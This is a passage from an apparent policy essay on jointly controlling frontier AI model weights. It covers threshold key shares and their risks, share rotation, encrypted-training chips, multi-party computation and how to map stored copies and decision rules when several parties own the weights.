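The parties may not fail independently. If all five keep their shares in the same brand of device, and there is a 2 per cent chance that a thief finds a flaw in it and can take every share, the chance of exposing a 3-of-5 key rises from 0.9 to about 2.8 per cent. Most of the risk then comes from the device. Four allied governments might also stop cooperating at the same time for the same reason, and under Forethought's rule four founders are enough to block the key.

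A thief can also collect shares over several years. If the 10 per cent chance applies to each year and a stolen share stays useful, each party has about a 27 per cent chance of losing its share within three years, and the chance of exposing a 3-of-5 key rises to about 13 per cent. The parties can prevent this by replacing all the shares every year, because old shares do not work with new ones. The chance of exposing the key within three years then falls to about 2.5 per cent.

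The owners also have to destroy the old shares, since any three of those can still unlock the key. The same problem arises when they expel a member. They can issue new shares to everyone else, but they have to trust that at least three of the original five holders deleted their old ones.

The main limitation of a divided key is that it protects only encrypted copies. Once enough parties have released their shares, the site running the model has the decrypted weights, and the other parties can't restrain it by withholding their shares. If the American government took over a data centre that was serving Forethought's model, the weights would already be decrypted, so the government wouldn't need anyone's permission to decrypt them.

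The site that trained the model has the same power earlier, because it holds the weights before anyone encrypts them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using chips that encrypt weights during training, so that nobody could use the weights outside an approved environment without a key. A multilateral body would issue the keys, possibly with several parties approving each release. Governments would have to restrict large training runs to these chips, and a developer could still avoid the encryption by training on older or unrestricted chips.

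*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes two ways to share control of a model while it is running. The parties could upload their program to protected hardware and check its attestation before releasing their shares. This has the same weaknesses against physical attack as any other confidential computing. They could also use secure multi-party computation, in which each parameter is divided into shares and the parties calculate the model's answers together without assembling it. No single site would then hold the whole model, but the parties would have to exchange huge amounts of data for every answer, and nobody runs a frontier model this way.

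### What survives of the asset-container model

OCTAVE Allegro's container map works even when the weights have no single owner. A weakness in a university server endangers the copy stored there whether the university, its partners or a government has the best claim to it. The owners can agree that a container exists while disputing who should make decisions about it. The map may be more useful when ownership is shared, because each owner can see where the others' choices put its own interests at risk.

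A map of where the copies are is harder to compile when the weights have several owners. Owners that distrust one another have reasons to hide copies, and a partner country might keep a secret one because it fears losing access. A neutral inspector or secretariat could keep the map and have the right to visit each site. The owners would also need a separate record of who holds each key share and when the shares were last replaced.

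A custodian, such as a storage company or data centre, can accept written requirements from several owners as easily as from one, but only if the requirements are consistent and it knows who can authorise changes to them. It should refuse the weights until both conditions are met.

Shared weights have no single owner unless the parties create a company and actually give up their separate claims. In the worked map of one developer's weights, the vice-president's name appeared in nearly every row of the last column. For shared weights, that column needs a rule instead of a name, such as "any three of the five members", and the rule may differ by action. A sensible agreement might let any one member stop the service for 48 hours, but require three to unlock a stored copy and four to approve a new site or delete the last copy.
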